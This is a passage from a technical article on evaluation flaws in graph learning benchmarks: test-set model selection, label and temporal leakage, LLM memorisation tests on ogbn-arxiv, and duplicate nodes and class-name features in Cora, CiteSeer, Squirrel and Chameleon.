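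The number of labels can also change the order of the models. On PubMed with 20 labels per class, studies disagree about whether the GCN or the GAT is better. The GAT leads by 0.9 points on the random splits of Shchur and colleagues and on those of Fey and Lenssen, but the GCN leads by 0.9 on those of Klicpera and colleagues. With half the nodes or more for training, the GCN leads in both available comparisons, by 1.5 points on the random folds of Jami and colleagues and by 3.0 in Zou and colleagues' results. A ranking from one protocol is therefore poor evidence about the ranking under the other, even when all the models are evaluated on the same split.

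## How does information about the test nodes reach the model?

In the transductive setting, a model may use everything about the test nodes except their labels. Leakage is information that reaches the model or influences model selection but would not be available in the situation the test represents. Whether information counts as leakage therefore depends on that situation.

The transductive setting suits an archive in which some papers lack labels, but a website that classifies new papers on the day they appear has less information about them.

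| Information | Completing an archive | Sorting papers as they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the test papers, during training | fair | leak |
| Citations made by the test papers | fair | fair when predicting, leak in training |
| Later papers that cite the test papers | fair | leak |
| True labels of the test papers | leak | leak |
| Test scores, when choosing a model | leak | leak |

If it is fair for a GNN to use information about the test nodes, it is also fair for the methods it is compared with. In *Big Claims, Small Margins*, Podstawski (2026) compared simple text classifiers with methods that combine graphs and large language models (LLMs). The classifiers weight each word by how rare it is, and Podstawski computed these weights from all nodes, including test nodes, without using any labels. A GNN has access to the same text, so computing the weights from the training nodes alone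 would have put the simple classifiers at a disadvantage.

### Choosing a model by its test score

If a researcher chooses the stopping point, settings or architecture using the test set instead of the validation set, the reported score is the highest of many, partly through luck.

In the earlier example, the same bias made the best score among 20 equally accurate variants about 1.2 points too high. With ten variants it would be about one point, and with 100 about 1.6. Real settings, especially neighbouring epochs of a single run, tend to produce errors on the same papers, which makes the bias smaller. Averaging over random seeds removes only part of it, because on a fixed split every run uses the same test papers.

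Podstawski read the released code of several recent methods for graphs with text and found selection on the test set at three levels:

- **Settings.** LLM4HeG, a method for graphs whose linked nodes often differ in class, picks its learning rate and weight penalty by the highest mean test accuracy over ten seeds. The repository of GIT, a graph model pretrained for many tasks, contains searches that maximise mean test accuracy.
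- **Checkpoints.** One paper's script for its GNN baselines keeps the version of each network with the best test accuracy. This favours the baselines, so it would make the paper's own method look worse.
- **Rounds.** A method in which an LLM and a GNN teach each other over several rounds reports the accuracy of the best round, and the rounds log test accuracy.

To measure the effect, Podstawski repeated LLM4HeG's search for two GNNs and an MLP, with the same grid, seeds and rule for choosing the epoch. Choosing settings by test score instead of validation score raised accuracy by an average of 0.30 points across 15 combinations of dataset and model, and by at most 0.91. Some gain was inevitable, since the setting with the best test score can't score below the one that validation would have picked. The average gain is about as large as the GAT's lead over the GCN on random Cora splits in the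 2018 study. It is too small to explain a lead of several points, but it could decide a close ranking if only one of the models compared benefits.

Podstawski does not extend the estimate to the full LLM4HeG method, which has more parts to tune than the three models in the reconstruction. The estimate is also limited because the released code may differ from the code that produced the published tables.

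An older case involves ASGCN, a variant of the GCN that saves computation by sampling each node's neighbours. When Zou and colleagues ran the released code for their 2019 comparison, they wrote that it "seems to have a bug" that leaked test information during validation. They corrected the code and chose the final model by validation performance. They did not specify which information had leaked, which matters because a transductive test allows the model to use the features of test nodes, but no test allows it to use their labels.

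With the corrected code and the high-label protocol, ASGCN scored 87.2 on Cora, 79.0 on CiteSeer and 89.8 on PubMed. It still beat the GCN by 0.8, 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the bug cannot explain its whole advantage. Zou and colleagues gave no scores for the uncorrected code, so the size of the leak is unknown. They also took their GCN implementation from the ASGCN repository. Borrowing code this way is normal and usually sensible, but it can spread a fault in one release to the baselines of later papers.

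### Test labels in the training data

Self-training is a common method when few nodes have labels. A model predicts classes for unlabelled nodes, then trains on its high-confidence predictions as if they were labels. This is fair in a transductive test even when the unlabelled nodes include test nodes, because the method never uses their true labels.

Podstawski found that the released code for GNN-as-Judge trains on test labels. The method selects nodes for which a GNN and an LLM predict the same label. The code draws these nodes from the test pool and retrains the GNN on their true labels instead of the predicted ones. It then trains the LLM on the GNN's new predictions, so the leaked information reaches both models.

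Suppose the two models agree on 600 test nodes and are right about 540 of them. Proper self-training would use all 600 predictions, including the 60 wrong ones. The released code would replace those 60 with the correct labels, and if the same nodes later counted towards the score, the model would be tested on labels it had trained on. Podstawski could not tell whether the published results came from this code. The code also tests the LLM on 1,000 sampled nodes but the GNN on the whole test set, which makes their scores harder to compare.

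### Claims about unseen nodes

In transductive evaluation, training uses the features of test nodes that neighbour labelled nodes, so the test score is weak evidence of how the model would perform on unseen nodes.

An inductive test would remove the test nodes and their edges, train the model on what remains, then restore them and predict with the weights fixed. On the Planetoid split of Cora, this removes 37% of the papers, and an average training paper loses the same share of its neighbours if the test papers are spread evenly. Under Shchur and colleagues' protocol, where the test set is 2,135 of 2,485 papers, an average training paper would go from about four neighbours to 0.6, so most of the remaining papers would have none.

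Any drop in accuracy after such a change would come both from testing the model on unseen papers and from training it on a much sparser graph. The Planetoid split leaves 1,068 Cora papers out of its training, validation and test sets. Keeping these in the training graph without labels would be a partial solution, since the model would still have ordinary neighbourhoods to learn from.

The 2016 Planetoid paper was early in comparing the transductive and inductive settings on the same graphs. The transductive version of its method learned a separate vector for every node from that node's position in the graph, while the inductive version computed the vector from the node's features.

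| Dataset | Transductive Planetoid | Inductive Planetoid |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75.7 | 61.2 |
| CiteSeer | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| PubMed | 75.7 | 77.2 |

The inductive version scored 14.5 points lower than the transductive one on Cora but slightly higher on the other two graphs. These differences aren't due only to access to test nodes, since the versions also learn in different ways. The inductive version doesn't use a new paper's citations, even to predict its class. A GNN can use those citations once the paper arrives, so it might lose much less accuracy on Cora. Still, the results show that the effect of going inductive can't be inferred from a transductive score and may vary widely between citation graphs.

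### Citations from later papers

Even if a model never trains on a test paper, the graph may contain information from after the paper's publication. In the four-paper chain from the first section, two propagation steps moved paper B slightly closer to genetics than to neural networks. Suppose B cites A, the paper about neural networks, and C and D appeared some years later. With only A and B in the graph, B's vector is (0.50, 0), which points to neural networks, so the later papers changed the prediction.

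A model classifying papers in a completed archive can use later papers that cite them, but a model classifying a paper on the day it appears cannot. Random splits ignore this difference because they scatter training and test papers across all years. The usual practice of treating citations as undirected also lets information pass from later papers to the earlier papers they cite.

The amount of such information can be estimated from the share of the test papers' links that come from papers citing them. Every citation has one citing and one cited paper, so papers in a closed graph receive as many citations on average as they make. If the test papers are chosen at random, about half of their links therefore come from papers that cite them, and nearly all of those papers are later. The share is much lower if the test papers are the newest in the graph. *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural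 Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the test papers in ogbn-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 computer science papers, make 11.1 citations within the graph on average and receive 1.33. These test papers date from 2019, and only 11% of their links come from citing papers.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose without the later half of its links. In a robustness experiment, Guo, Wang and colleagues deleted half of the edges at random from CiteSeer, PubMed and two other graphs. The GAT's average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, while DeepWalk and Node2vec, which learn from links alone, lost almost ten. The GAT received text embeddings from a language model, which are richer than the usual bags of words and may have compensated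 for the missing links. Random deletion also differs from removing later papers, which would leave the newest papers' neighbourhoods intact and strip the oldest ones of most of their links. Still, the result suggests that temporal leakage would help methods that depend on structure far more than those that can also use the text.

Guo and colleagues also test models across time, training on arXiv papers from 2010 or earlier and testing on papers from 2017 or later. Accuracy drops, but research topics and vocabulary changed over those seven years, so a model could do worse on the later papers even if no information had leaked. Isolating leakage would require keeping the same training labels and test papers and comparing predictions with and without the papers published after each test paper. The usual version of Cora has no publication dates, but Zou and colleagues recovered the titles of 2,680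 of its papers, so many of the dates could be looked up.

### A measured case of temporal leakage

The best measurements come from graphs in which every edge has a timestamp, rather than from citation or co-purchase graphs. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited four such datasets from the Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB) in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*. The task is to predict how a node's future interactions will be divided among other nodes, such as how a user's listening will be spread over music genres.

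They gave each label two times. The query time $t_q$ is when the model must predict it, and the availability time $t_a$ is when the last interaction that it summarises is over. An evaluation is free of temporal leakage if, for every prediction, the model has received only

- edges with a timestamp earlier than $t_q$, and
- earlier labels $y'$ with $t_a(y') \le t_q$.

None of the four datasets met both conditions. Wang, Qu and colleagues compared the labels in the three daily datasets with the edges of many different days and found that each label describes a single day, about five days after its timestamp, rather than the whole week after it, as the documentation says. The evaluation program gave the model each label right after its timestamp, as a past result to learn from. A model predicting Tuesday's label could therefore use Monday's label, which describes the following Saturday.

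The fourth dataset, on trade between countries, leaked the answers through its edges. All trade in a given year has the same timestamp, and the program processed the whole year's edges before the model had to predict that year's totals, so a simple counter with no learned parameters achieved a perfect score.

With the leaks closed, every method that used past labels on the daily datasets lost between 3% and 17% of its score, which measures how well the method ranks the top ten items. The scores of methods that used only edges hardly changed. Past labels had seemed more informative than edges under the old procedure, but that advantage reversed on the music data and nearly vanished on the other two datasets. The ranking of methods also changed, and the best configuration of NAVIS, the leading method, switched from labels to edges.

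The effect sizes do not carry over to Cora, where no model receives a stream of past labels, though the pattern may well. A leak helps only methods that can exploit it, so an unchanged score for a simple baseline does not prove that the comparison is free of leaks. On the trade data, even a well-known temporal GNN gained little from edges that gave a simple counting method every answer.

### What a language model may have read

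LLMs bring in information from outside the graph through their training text, which may include the papers in a benchmark and perhaps the benchmark files. Training on a test paper's abstract resembles transductive access, since the words are available to every method anyway, but training on its label would be a leak. This is a realistic concern for ogbn-arxiv, because its labels are the subject categories that arXiv shows on its website.

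Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs*, came across a suspicious result. They asked ChatGPT to classify papers from ogbn-arxiv without any training examples, and changed only how the prompt described the 40 possible categories:

| Description of the categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| arXiv codes, such as "arxiv cs.CV" | 48.5 |
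| Plain names, such as "computer vision" | 51.8 |
| The general phrase "arxiv cs subcategory" | 74.5 |

They tested only 200 papers at a time, but sampling error cannot explain a gap of 26 points. The third wording might have led ChatGPT to recall the papers' arXiv entries, but it worked about as well on papers from after 2023 that were not in the training data. The wording may instead have steered ChatGPT towards the way arXiv classifies papers. Many papers fit several categories, and Chen and colleagues judged some of the "wrong" answers reasonable.

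Huang and colleagues built a dataset, arxiv-2023, to test for memorisation directly. They sampled computer science papers published in 2023 and added the papers within two citation links of them, which gave a graph of 33,868 papers. Neither ChatGPT nor LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, could have seen the test papers in training, because their training data ended in September 2021 and September 2022 respectively.

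A lower score on arxiv-2023 would not be enough to show memorisation, since the new papers might simply be harder. Huang and colleagues therefore used GNNs as a control. A GNN trained from scratch has no memory of either dataset, so any memorisation should appear as an extra drop for the LLM:

$$(\text{LLM}_{\text{old}} - \text{LLM}_{\text{new}}) - (\text{GNN}_{\text{old}} - \text{GNN}_{\text{new}})$$

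These are the results when the models had both titles and abstracts:

| Method | ogbn-arxiv | arxiv-2023 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, test paper only | 74.0 | 73.5 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT, with neighbours' titles and known labels | 75.1 | 73.8 | 1.3 |
| GCN | 75.4 | 70.3 | 5.1 |
| GraphSAGE | 75.0 | 70.9 | 4.1 |

ChatGPT lost less than the GNNs, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. With titles alone, ChatGPT lost between 1.6 and 5.7 points depending on the prompt, so it did not always lose less than the GCN (4.5) or GraphSAGE (5.3). The smaller LLaMA-2-7B lost 6.7 points with abstracts, 1.6 more than the GCN, but with titles alone it lost slightly less than the GCN. Huang and colleagues concluded that there was no substantial evidence of leakage, but warned that other methods might still draw out what an LLM has memorised.

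The control is imperfect because the GNNs had a much smaller graph to learn from in arxiv-2023, which could lower their accuracy without affecting an LLM that needs no training. Their drop would then overstate how much harder the new papers are, and the formula could hide a real effect of memorisation. If the two sets of papers were equally hard for ChatGPT, the raw drop in its accuracy would limit that effect to about half a point when it saw just the test paper's title and abstract.

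*Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with LLaMA-2-13B. Without further training, the model gained 2.5 points on arxiv-2023 when the prompt contained only the test paper and 0.4 when it also contained the direct neighbours, but lost 2.9 when it contained neighbours two links away. The average change was close to zero. After fine-tuning, the model lost an average of 0.4 points over the same three prompts, compared with 4.6 for the GCN and 2.9 for Graphormer, a transformer for graphs. This study, too, found at most a minimal effect from leakage.

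Results on Cora also suggest that ChatGPT had not memorised the labels, since a model that had should have done far better. ChatGPT classified 66% of Cora papers correctly in Huang and colleagues' tests and 67% in those of Chen and colleagues, whose GCN reached 82% with 20 labels per class. On PubMed, ChatGPT scored 91% and the GCN 81%, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because the GCN had only 60 labels and the classes are types of diabetes, which an abstract may name.

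Two studies designed to detect memorisation of ogbn-arxiv found no clear sign of it in LLMs whose training data ended in 2021 or 2022. These findings may not extend to current models. A model with a later cutoff may also have been trained on the 2023 papers, which would make comparing them with older papers uninformative. Wang, Dai and colleagues included newer systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro elsewhere in their study, but ran the leakage test on LLaMA-2. Testing each new generation of models requires papers published after their training cutoff.

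There is also little evidence from outside citation networks. *A Survey of Cross-domain Graph Learning* (2025) notes that attempts to build leakage-free datasets had been limited to citations. A similar test for the Amazon graphs would need products and reviews from after a model's training cutoff, along with new co-purchase data.

### Graph foundation models and overlapping graphs

A graph foundation model is trained on several graphs and then applied to others with little or no further training. Its tests are supposed to show that it works on an unfamiliar graph. In *Learning Graph Foundation Models on Riemannian Graph-of-Graphs*, Liu, Ding and Xie (2026) use a common design in which, for each of ten benchmark graphs, they pretrain on the other nine and test on the one left out.

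Even when a model is pretrained and tested on different datasets, the same paper may appear in both. Cora and Cora-Full both come from McCallum's collection, so a model pretrained on one and tested on the other could be tested on papers and citations it was trained on. Cora and CiteSeer might also overlap, since both came from automatic collections of computer science papers from the late 1990s. These graphs are public, unlike an LLM's training data, so researchers could match titles across them, remove shared papers from the pretraining data and measure the change in the test score.

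Overlap gives a model an opportunity to memorise, and some models can make little use of it. GraphAny, which Gutteridge, Bronstein and Dong (2026), in *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize over Architecture?*, trained on Cora and evaluated on 25 benchmarks, is a good example. It combines five simple linear models, each of the form $\hat{Y} = SXW$. The matrix $S$ fixes how a node's features mix with those of its neighbours up to two links away. GraphAny computes $W$ afresh on every new graph from that graph's own labelled nodes:

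$$W^* = (SX)_L^{+}\, Y_L$$

Here $L$ marks the labelled nodes and $^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution. GraphAny carries over from Cora only a small network that weights the predictions of the five models. The network's inputs are the distances between those predictions, so it receives no words or class names and can store almost nothing about particular papers. An overlap would be more worrying for Liu and colleagues' model, because it pretrains an encoder on the features and structure of the graphs themselves.

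Pretraining data can overlap with test data in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Paris – capital of – France". *SEMMA* (2025) examined the 54 datasets used to test ULTRA, a foundation model that predicts missing facts, and found that 30 had at least one triple from the test graph in the pretraining data. The overlap arose because many of the datasets derive from the same few sources, such as Freebase and WordNet, much as Cora and Cora-Full share a source. A shared triple may be a fact that surrounds a test question or, more seriously, the answer itself. The count doesn't show how much the overlap raised ULTRA's scores, since a single shared triple was enough to include a dataset among the 30.

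## How many papers are duplicated, and do the features contain the answer?

The same paper can also appear more than once within a single graph. Zou and colleagues found in 2019 that 32 of Cora's 2,708 nodes (1.2%) and 161 of CiteSeer's 3,327 (4.8%) belong to duplicated papers. They also found that 42.3% of Cora papers and 61.8% of CiteSeer papers have the name of their own class among their features. The duplicates are too few to matter much when a model trains on 20 papers per class, but under the high-label protocol they could change which of two closely matched models scores higher. It is doubtful that having class names among the features is a fault.

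### Tracing the papers

The files that researchers download contain only numbers, so to identify the papers in Cora, Zou and colleagues went back to McCallum's original collection, which has titles, authors, abstracts and references as plain text. The collection had the wrong title for 474 of the papers, and academic search engines could hardly find them. The researchers searched for these by hand, using the authors, abstracts, references and word features, and failed to trace only nine papers. The 32 duplicated nodes represent 13 different papers, so at least one paper appears three times or more. McCallum's collection already contained many duplicates, and some of them carried over into the extract that became the benchmark.

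CiteSeer's original download links no longer worked, but a backup copy had titles and abstracts for 3,186 papers, the same number as in *DeKoR*'s version of CiteSeer. Zou and colleagues found another 81 by searching Google Scholar for authors and years. The 161 duplicated nodes represent 80 different papers, so 79 must appear twice and one three times.

Some copies of the same paper have different labels, either because a label is wrong or because the paper fits two classes. Zou and colleagues chose a label by hand when they merged such copies, but did not report how many there were. A model that gives both copies the same class must get at least one wrong, so repeating a label learned from one copy counts as an error on the other. Some nodes without duplicates are also mislabelled, and *GraphCleaner* (2023) introduced a method for detecting and correcting these errors in popular graph datasets.

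CiteSeer also has 15 nodes with no words. Only the other 3,312 came with word features, and the benchmark fills in zeros for these 15, so an MLP must give them all the same class. They make up 0.5% of the graph, or about three nodes in a random test set of 665, so they can hardly affect a comparison.

### How much can a copy in the training set help?

A duplicate helps most directly when one copy is in the test set and the other is in the training set with the same label. Suppose a graph has $N$ nodes, including $m$ duplicated pairs, and the split is random. The expected number of test nodes with a copy in the training set is

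$$2m \cdot \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{N} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{N-1}$$

The factor of two is there because either copy can be the one in the test set. Treating CiteSeer's duplicates as 80 pairs gives these results:

| CiteSeer split | Training nodes | Test nodes | Test nodes with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetoid sizes | 120 | 1,000 | 1.7 (0.2%) |
| All nodes outside validation and test | 1,827 | 1,000 | 26 (2.6%) |
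| 60% training, 20% validation, 20% test | 1,996 | 665 | 19 (2.9%) |

The exact counts for Cora depend on how the 32 nodes are divided among the 13 papers. Under any division, though, about one of the 1,000 test nodes has a duplicate in the training set at Planetoid sizes, and about five of 542 do under a 60/20/20 split.

The CiteSeer percentages are upper bounds on the average direct gain, because a model can copy a training label only for test papers whose duplicates are in the training set. The full gain of 2.9 points is very unlikely, since the model would have to classify all 19 papers correctly with the duplicates and all 19 incorrectly without them. The GCN classifies 77.4% of CiteSeer test papers correctly under the high-label protocol, so it would probably get most of the 19 right without the duplicates. If it had the same accuracy on these papers, perfect copying would correct about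 four of them, a gain of 0.7 points. Pairs with conflicting labels would reduce the gain further.

The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. Copies in the validation set can favour settings that make a model memorise. A label can also spread from one copy to the other through papers linked to both, even if the model never matches their words. The Planetoid split is fixed, so its actual number of matched pairs, which anyone with a list of the duplicates could count, may differ from the expected 1.7.

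Even so, a gain of 0.7 points is as large as many of the differences between leading models. It would distort a ranking only if some models benefited from the copies more than others, as happened on two Wikipedia graphs.

### Squirrel and Chameleon

*A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that duplicates can change results. Researchers had long tested models for heterophily, the opposite of homophily, on two graphs called Squirrel and Chameleon. In these graphs, nodes are English Wikipedia articles, edges are links between them, and features record which nouns an article contains. The original task was to predict an article's average monthly traffic, which later researchers divided into five classes.

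Platonov and colleagues noticed large groups of nodes with exactly the same traffic and the same neighbours. In Chameleon, for example, 92 nodes all had a traffic figure of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Traffic can be any whole number up to about 850,000, so coincidence is implausible. Nearly every group matched one further node that had the same traffic and outgoing links but, unlike the others, also had incoming links. This node was probably the real article and the others errors in the data.

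By this definition, 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes (57%) and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 (61%) are duplicates. The groups are so large that a test node in one often has several copies in the training set. GraphSAGE classified 74.9% of the duplicates in Chameleon correctly but only 46.2% of the other nodes. On Squirrel, the figures were 51.7% and 34.7%.

Platonov and colleagues then removed the duplicates and compared 17 models on the original and filtered graphs. These are some of the accuracies, with each model's rank among the 17 in brackets:

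| Model | Squirrel, original | Squirrel, filtered | Chameleon, original | Chameleon, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9 (1) | 35.9 (10) | 77.9 (1) | 40.6 (4) |
| GloGNN | 61.2 (3) | 35.1 (14) | 70.0 (3) | 25.9 (17) |
| JacobiConv | 46.2 (5) | 29.7 (17) | 68.3 (4) | 39.0 (10) |
| FAGCN | 47.6 (4) | 41.1 (1) | 64.2 (5) | 41.9 (1) |
| GCN | 39.1 (6) | 39.5 (2) | 50.2 (10) | 40.9 (3) |

The first four models were designed for heterophilous graphs or for both heterophilous and homophilous graphs. FSGNN scored 30 points higher than the GCN on the original Squirrel dataset, but 3.6 points lower on the filtered version.

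Two simple models on Squirrel suggest that accuracy did not fall mainly because the filtered dataset was smaller or harder. A network that used only the features improved from 33.9% to 36.6% after filtering. When the same network also received each node's row of the adjacency matrix, which lists its neighbours, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 38.4%. The second model could match a test article's neighbours to those of a training article and copy the label, even when the words of the two articles differed.

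The new ranking on filtered Chameleon is uncertain because the dataset has only 890 nodes and most models' accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 5 points. FAGCN's 1.3-point lead over FSGNN could easily be noise, but FSGNN's 37-point drop after filtering is far too large to be explained that way.

*The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026) leaves out both graphs because of the duplicates, while *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) keeps the original versions in its main table because their splits are standard. It reports results on the filtered versions in an appendix.

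The effect can't be this large on Cora and CiteSeer, because they have far fewer duplicates and most of CiteSeer's duplicates come in pairs. But the Wikipedia results show that models can differ greatly in how much they exploit copies, so an average effect across models would not establish whether comparing them is fair.

### Duplicates in the Amazon graphs

Finding duplicates in the Amazon graphs is harder, because nobody has traced their products the way Zou and colleagues traced papers. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Clarify Confused Nodes via Separated Learning*, searched for exact matches in the data instead. They used two definitions of a duplicate: nodes with the same label and the same neighbours, and nodes with the same label and the same features. Their duplication rates, in percent, include:

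| Dataset | Same label and neighbours | Same label and features |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 1.58 | 0.08 |
| Amazon Computers | 2.18 | 0.04 |
| PubMed | 29.46 | 0.02 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| Cora-Full | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| Chameleon, original | 46.03 | 13.31 |
| Squirrel, original | 36.28 | 3.65 |

In Amazon Photo, about six of the 7,650 products (0.08%) are exact copies. More products have the same neighbours as another product, about 120 in Photo and 300 in Computers, but these can be different products. On this evidence, exact copies are too rare to have much effect on the Amazon benchmarks.

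PubMed shows why matching neighbours are weak evidence of duplication. Nearly 30% of its 19,717 papers share their label and neighbours with another paper, but only about four share their label and features with another. This is probably because many papers have only one or two links. Two different papers on the same type of diabetes count as duplicates under the first definition if each is linked only to the same third paper, even though that shared neighbour is the kind of evidence a GNN should use.

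Zhou and colleagues excluded datasets with a duplication rate above 30%. This removed Squirrel and Chameleon but kept PubMed, which fell below the cutoff by about half a percentage point. A single threshold for this measure can't separate copied records from ordinary papers with few links.

Exact matching can also miss real duplicates. Two records of one CiteSeer paper may have different citations or words, and if their labels also differ, neither test counts them as duplicates. In the Amazon graphs, one product might be listed twice with different reviews and co-purchases. The low rates therefore show that few records are identical, but products may still be repeated. Estimating how often products repeat would require their names or descriptions.

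### Class names among the features

The features include words from the class names because Lu and Getoor (2003), in *Link-based Classification*, did not remove them when building the vocabulary. They reduced words to their stems, then removed only common function words and words found in fewer than ten documents. "Reinforcement", for example, easily passes the ten-document threshold in a collection of machine learning papers.

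Zou and colleagues counted how often these names occur in papers of the class and in papers of other classes. The last column of the table below, calculated from their counts, shows what share of the papers containing each name belongs to that class.

| Dataset | Class | Papers in class | Contain own class name | Other papers containing the name | Share from the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
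| Cora | Case-based | 298 | 50.7% | 205 | 42% |
| Cora | Theory | 351 | 23.9% | 224 | 27% |
| Cora | Probabilistic methods | 426 | 24.2% | 111 | 48% |
| Cora | Rule learning | 180 | 21.1% | 229 | 14% |
| Cora | Neural networks | 818 | 50.1% | 146 | 74% |
| Cora | Reinforcement learning | 217 | 61.8% | 22 | 86% |
| Cora | Genetic algorithms | 418 | 53.8% | 28 | 89% |
| CiteSeer | Artificial intelligence | 264 | 20.5% | 369 | 13% |
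| CiteSeer | Machine learning | 590 | 56.6% | 400 | 46% |
| CiteSeer | Information retrieval | 668 | 65.0% | 763 | 36% |
| CiteSeer | Database | 701 | 57.5% | 212 | 66% |
| CiteSeer | Agents | 596 | 87.4% | 236 | 69% |
| CiteSeer | Human-computer interface | 508 | 60.8% | 452 | 41% |

(The published percentages for CiteSeer papers of other classes are too high, because they divide by Cora's 2,708 papers instead of CiteSeer's 3,327. The counts in the table are unaffected.)

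The features are less revealing than the headline rates suggest. A Cora paper that mentions genetic algorithms almost certainly belongs to that class, but most papers that contain the name "rule learning" belong to other classes. Across all seven classes, a class name that appears in a Cora paper matches the paper's own class 54% of the time. In CiteSeer the figure is only 46%, although more papers there contain their own class name.

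Accuracies also show that class names in the features do not make the task trivial. Kipf and Welling's MLP, trained on the Planetoid split, classified 46.5% of CiteSeer test papers correctly, although 61.8% of all CiteSeer papers contain their own class name. A network may not learn which of the 3,703 words matter from only 20 examples per class, and the right name often appears alongside a wrong one.

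A GNN also receives these words from a paper's neighbours. Zou and colleagues report in a footnote that including a paper's references raises the share of Cora papers with their own class name from 42.3% to 86.1%, and add, "see what GCN learns!" Such a rise is expected in a homophilous graph, and it doesn't show that the GCN relies on class names, since the neighbours also supply many other useful words.

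### Leakage or ordinary text?

Class names in a paper's title or abstract are ordinary predictive text for this task, not leakage, because someone sorting a new paper would have both. If the abstract says "reinforcement learning", a good classifier should use that. Zou and colleagues nevertheless call the class names an information leak, and *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which proposed larger datasets, cites the rates they report as one reason to replace Cora and CiteSeer.

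Even if the features are legitimate, words that settle many cases on their own could make the benchmark a weaker test of whether a model can use citations. Class names may also give language models an advantage, because a language model has learned what "genetic algorithms" means before it is given any examples, while a GNN has to learn this from numbered columns.

A stronger objection would apply if the labels themselves came from the words. McCallum and colleagues had too few labelled papers to train an ordinary classifier for the 70 topics of their website. They gave each topic a few keywords, matched these against the papers to create preliminary labels, and improved the labels by repeatedly training a text classifier on them. If today's Cora labels came from that system, a model's accuracy would partly measure how well it imitates an older text classifier, including its mistakes. That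 is only a possibility, since Zou and colleagues credit Lu and Getoor with assigning the benchmark's labels. The counts above rule out simple matching by class name, because more than half of Cora's papers do not contain the name of their own class, and many contain the name of another.

### Do the rankings survive cleaning?

Zou and colleagues released cleaned versions called CoraR and CiteseerR. They merged the duplicates and removed papers they could not trace, leaving 2,680 papers in CoraR and 3,191 in CiteseerR. They also replaced the word columns with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. For CoraR, they averaged ready-made vectors for the words in each title and added two numbers for the title's length. For CiteseerR, they used BERT, a language model, to represent each title and abstract.

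The models' ranking changed under the high-label protocol. FastGCN and ASGCN are GCNs that sample nodes. DrGCN, Zou and colleagues' own model, is a GCN that learns a weight for each dimension of its input.

| Model | Cora | CoraR | CiteSeer | CiteseerR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| GAT | 87.2 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| FastGCN | 83.9 | 81.7 | 78.6 | 74.7 |
| ASGCN | 87.2 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 75.1 |
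| DrGCN | 86.8 | 86.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

The sampling methods led on CiteSeer but fell behind the GAT and DrGCN on CiteseerR. ASGCN lost 3.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the GAT. This comparison can't establish whether ASGCN had relied on duplicates and class names, because the features and the set of papers both changed. CoraR also discards the abstracts, so lower scores there may just reflect missing text.

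Zou and colleagues also tuned the models differently. The GAT sometimes failed to train on the new features with the usual dropout rate of 0.6, so they tried other rates and chose the one that performed best. They left most settings of the other models unchanged, although those settings had been chosen for word columns. This difference may have favoured the GAT.

Another of their experiments suggests that the new features explain much of the change on CiteseerR. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, raised the GCN from 74.9% to 77.5%. That equals DrGCN's result and nearly matches the plain GCN's 77.4% on the original CiteSeer. Since rescaling does not restore the duplicates or class names, their removal need not be the reason the plain GCN did worse.

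The embeddings may not have removed the class names' influence either. A title containing "neural networks" still produces a different vector from one containing "genetic algorithms". Zou and colleagues claim only to reduce the leak, but *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021), which adopted the cleaned graphs as grb-cora and grb-citeseer, says they solve the problem.

Separating the effects of duplicate papers and class names in the features would require three modified versions of each dataset. The first would only merge the duplicates, the second would only delete the feature columns for class names, and the third would make both changes. If every model were retuned on each version and tested on the same papers, the differences in performance would show how much each model gains from the duplicates and from the class names.

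## Do these datasets need a graph at all?

Whether a dataset needs its graph depends partly on how many labels the model gets. With plenty of labels, an MLP that doesn't use the edges appears to classify PubMed and the two Coauthor graphs about as well as a GCN. On Cora, it still trails the GCN by 15 to 20 points. With 20 labels per class, edges seem to help on all seven graphs, though not by much on Coauthor CS.

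Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from one study, *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (Katsman, Lou and Gilbert, 2024; journal version, *Revisiting Graph Learning Benchmarks*, 2026). Katsman, Lou and Gilbert tuned an MLP on each of the seven graphs and raised its accuracy on Amazon Computers from 44.9% to 82.6%. Their main comparison with GNNs probably mixes two protocols, but their second experiment is sounder.

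### What each baseline measures

A feature-only baseline shows how well the words alone predict a node's class, and label propagation does the same for the links. Shchur and colleagues ran two methods of each kind in 2018, with 20 training labels per class. The feature-only methods were an MLP and logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. The table gives the better method of each kind.

| Dataset | Features only | Edges only | GCN | GCN's lead over the better baseline |
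|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.2 | 74.4 | 81.5 | 7.1 |
| CiteSeer | 61.0 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 4.1 |
| PubMed | 70.0 | 72.3 | 77.8 | 5.5 |
| Amazon Computers | 64.1 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 7.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 73.0 | 83.9 | 91.2 | 7.3 |
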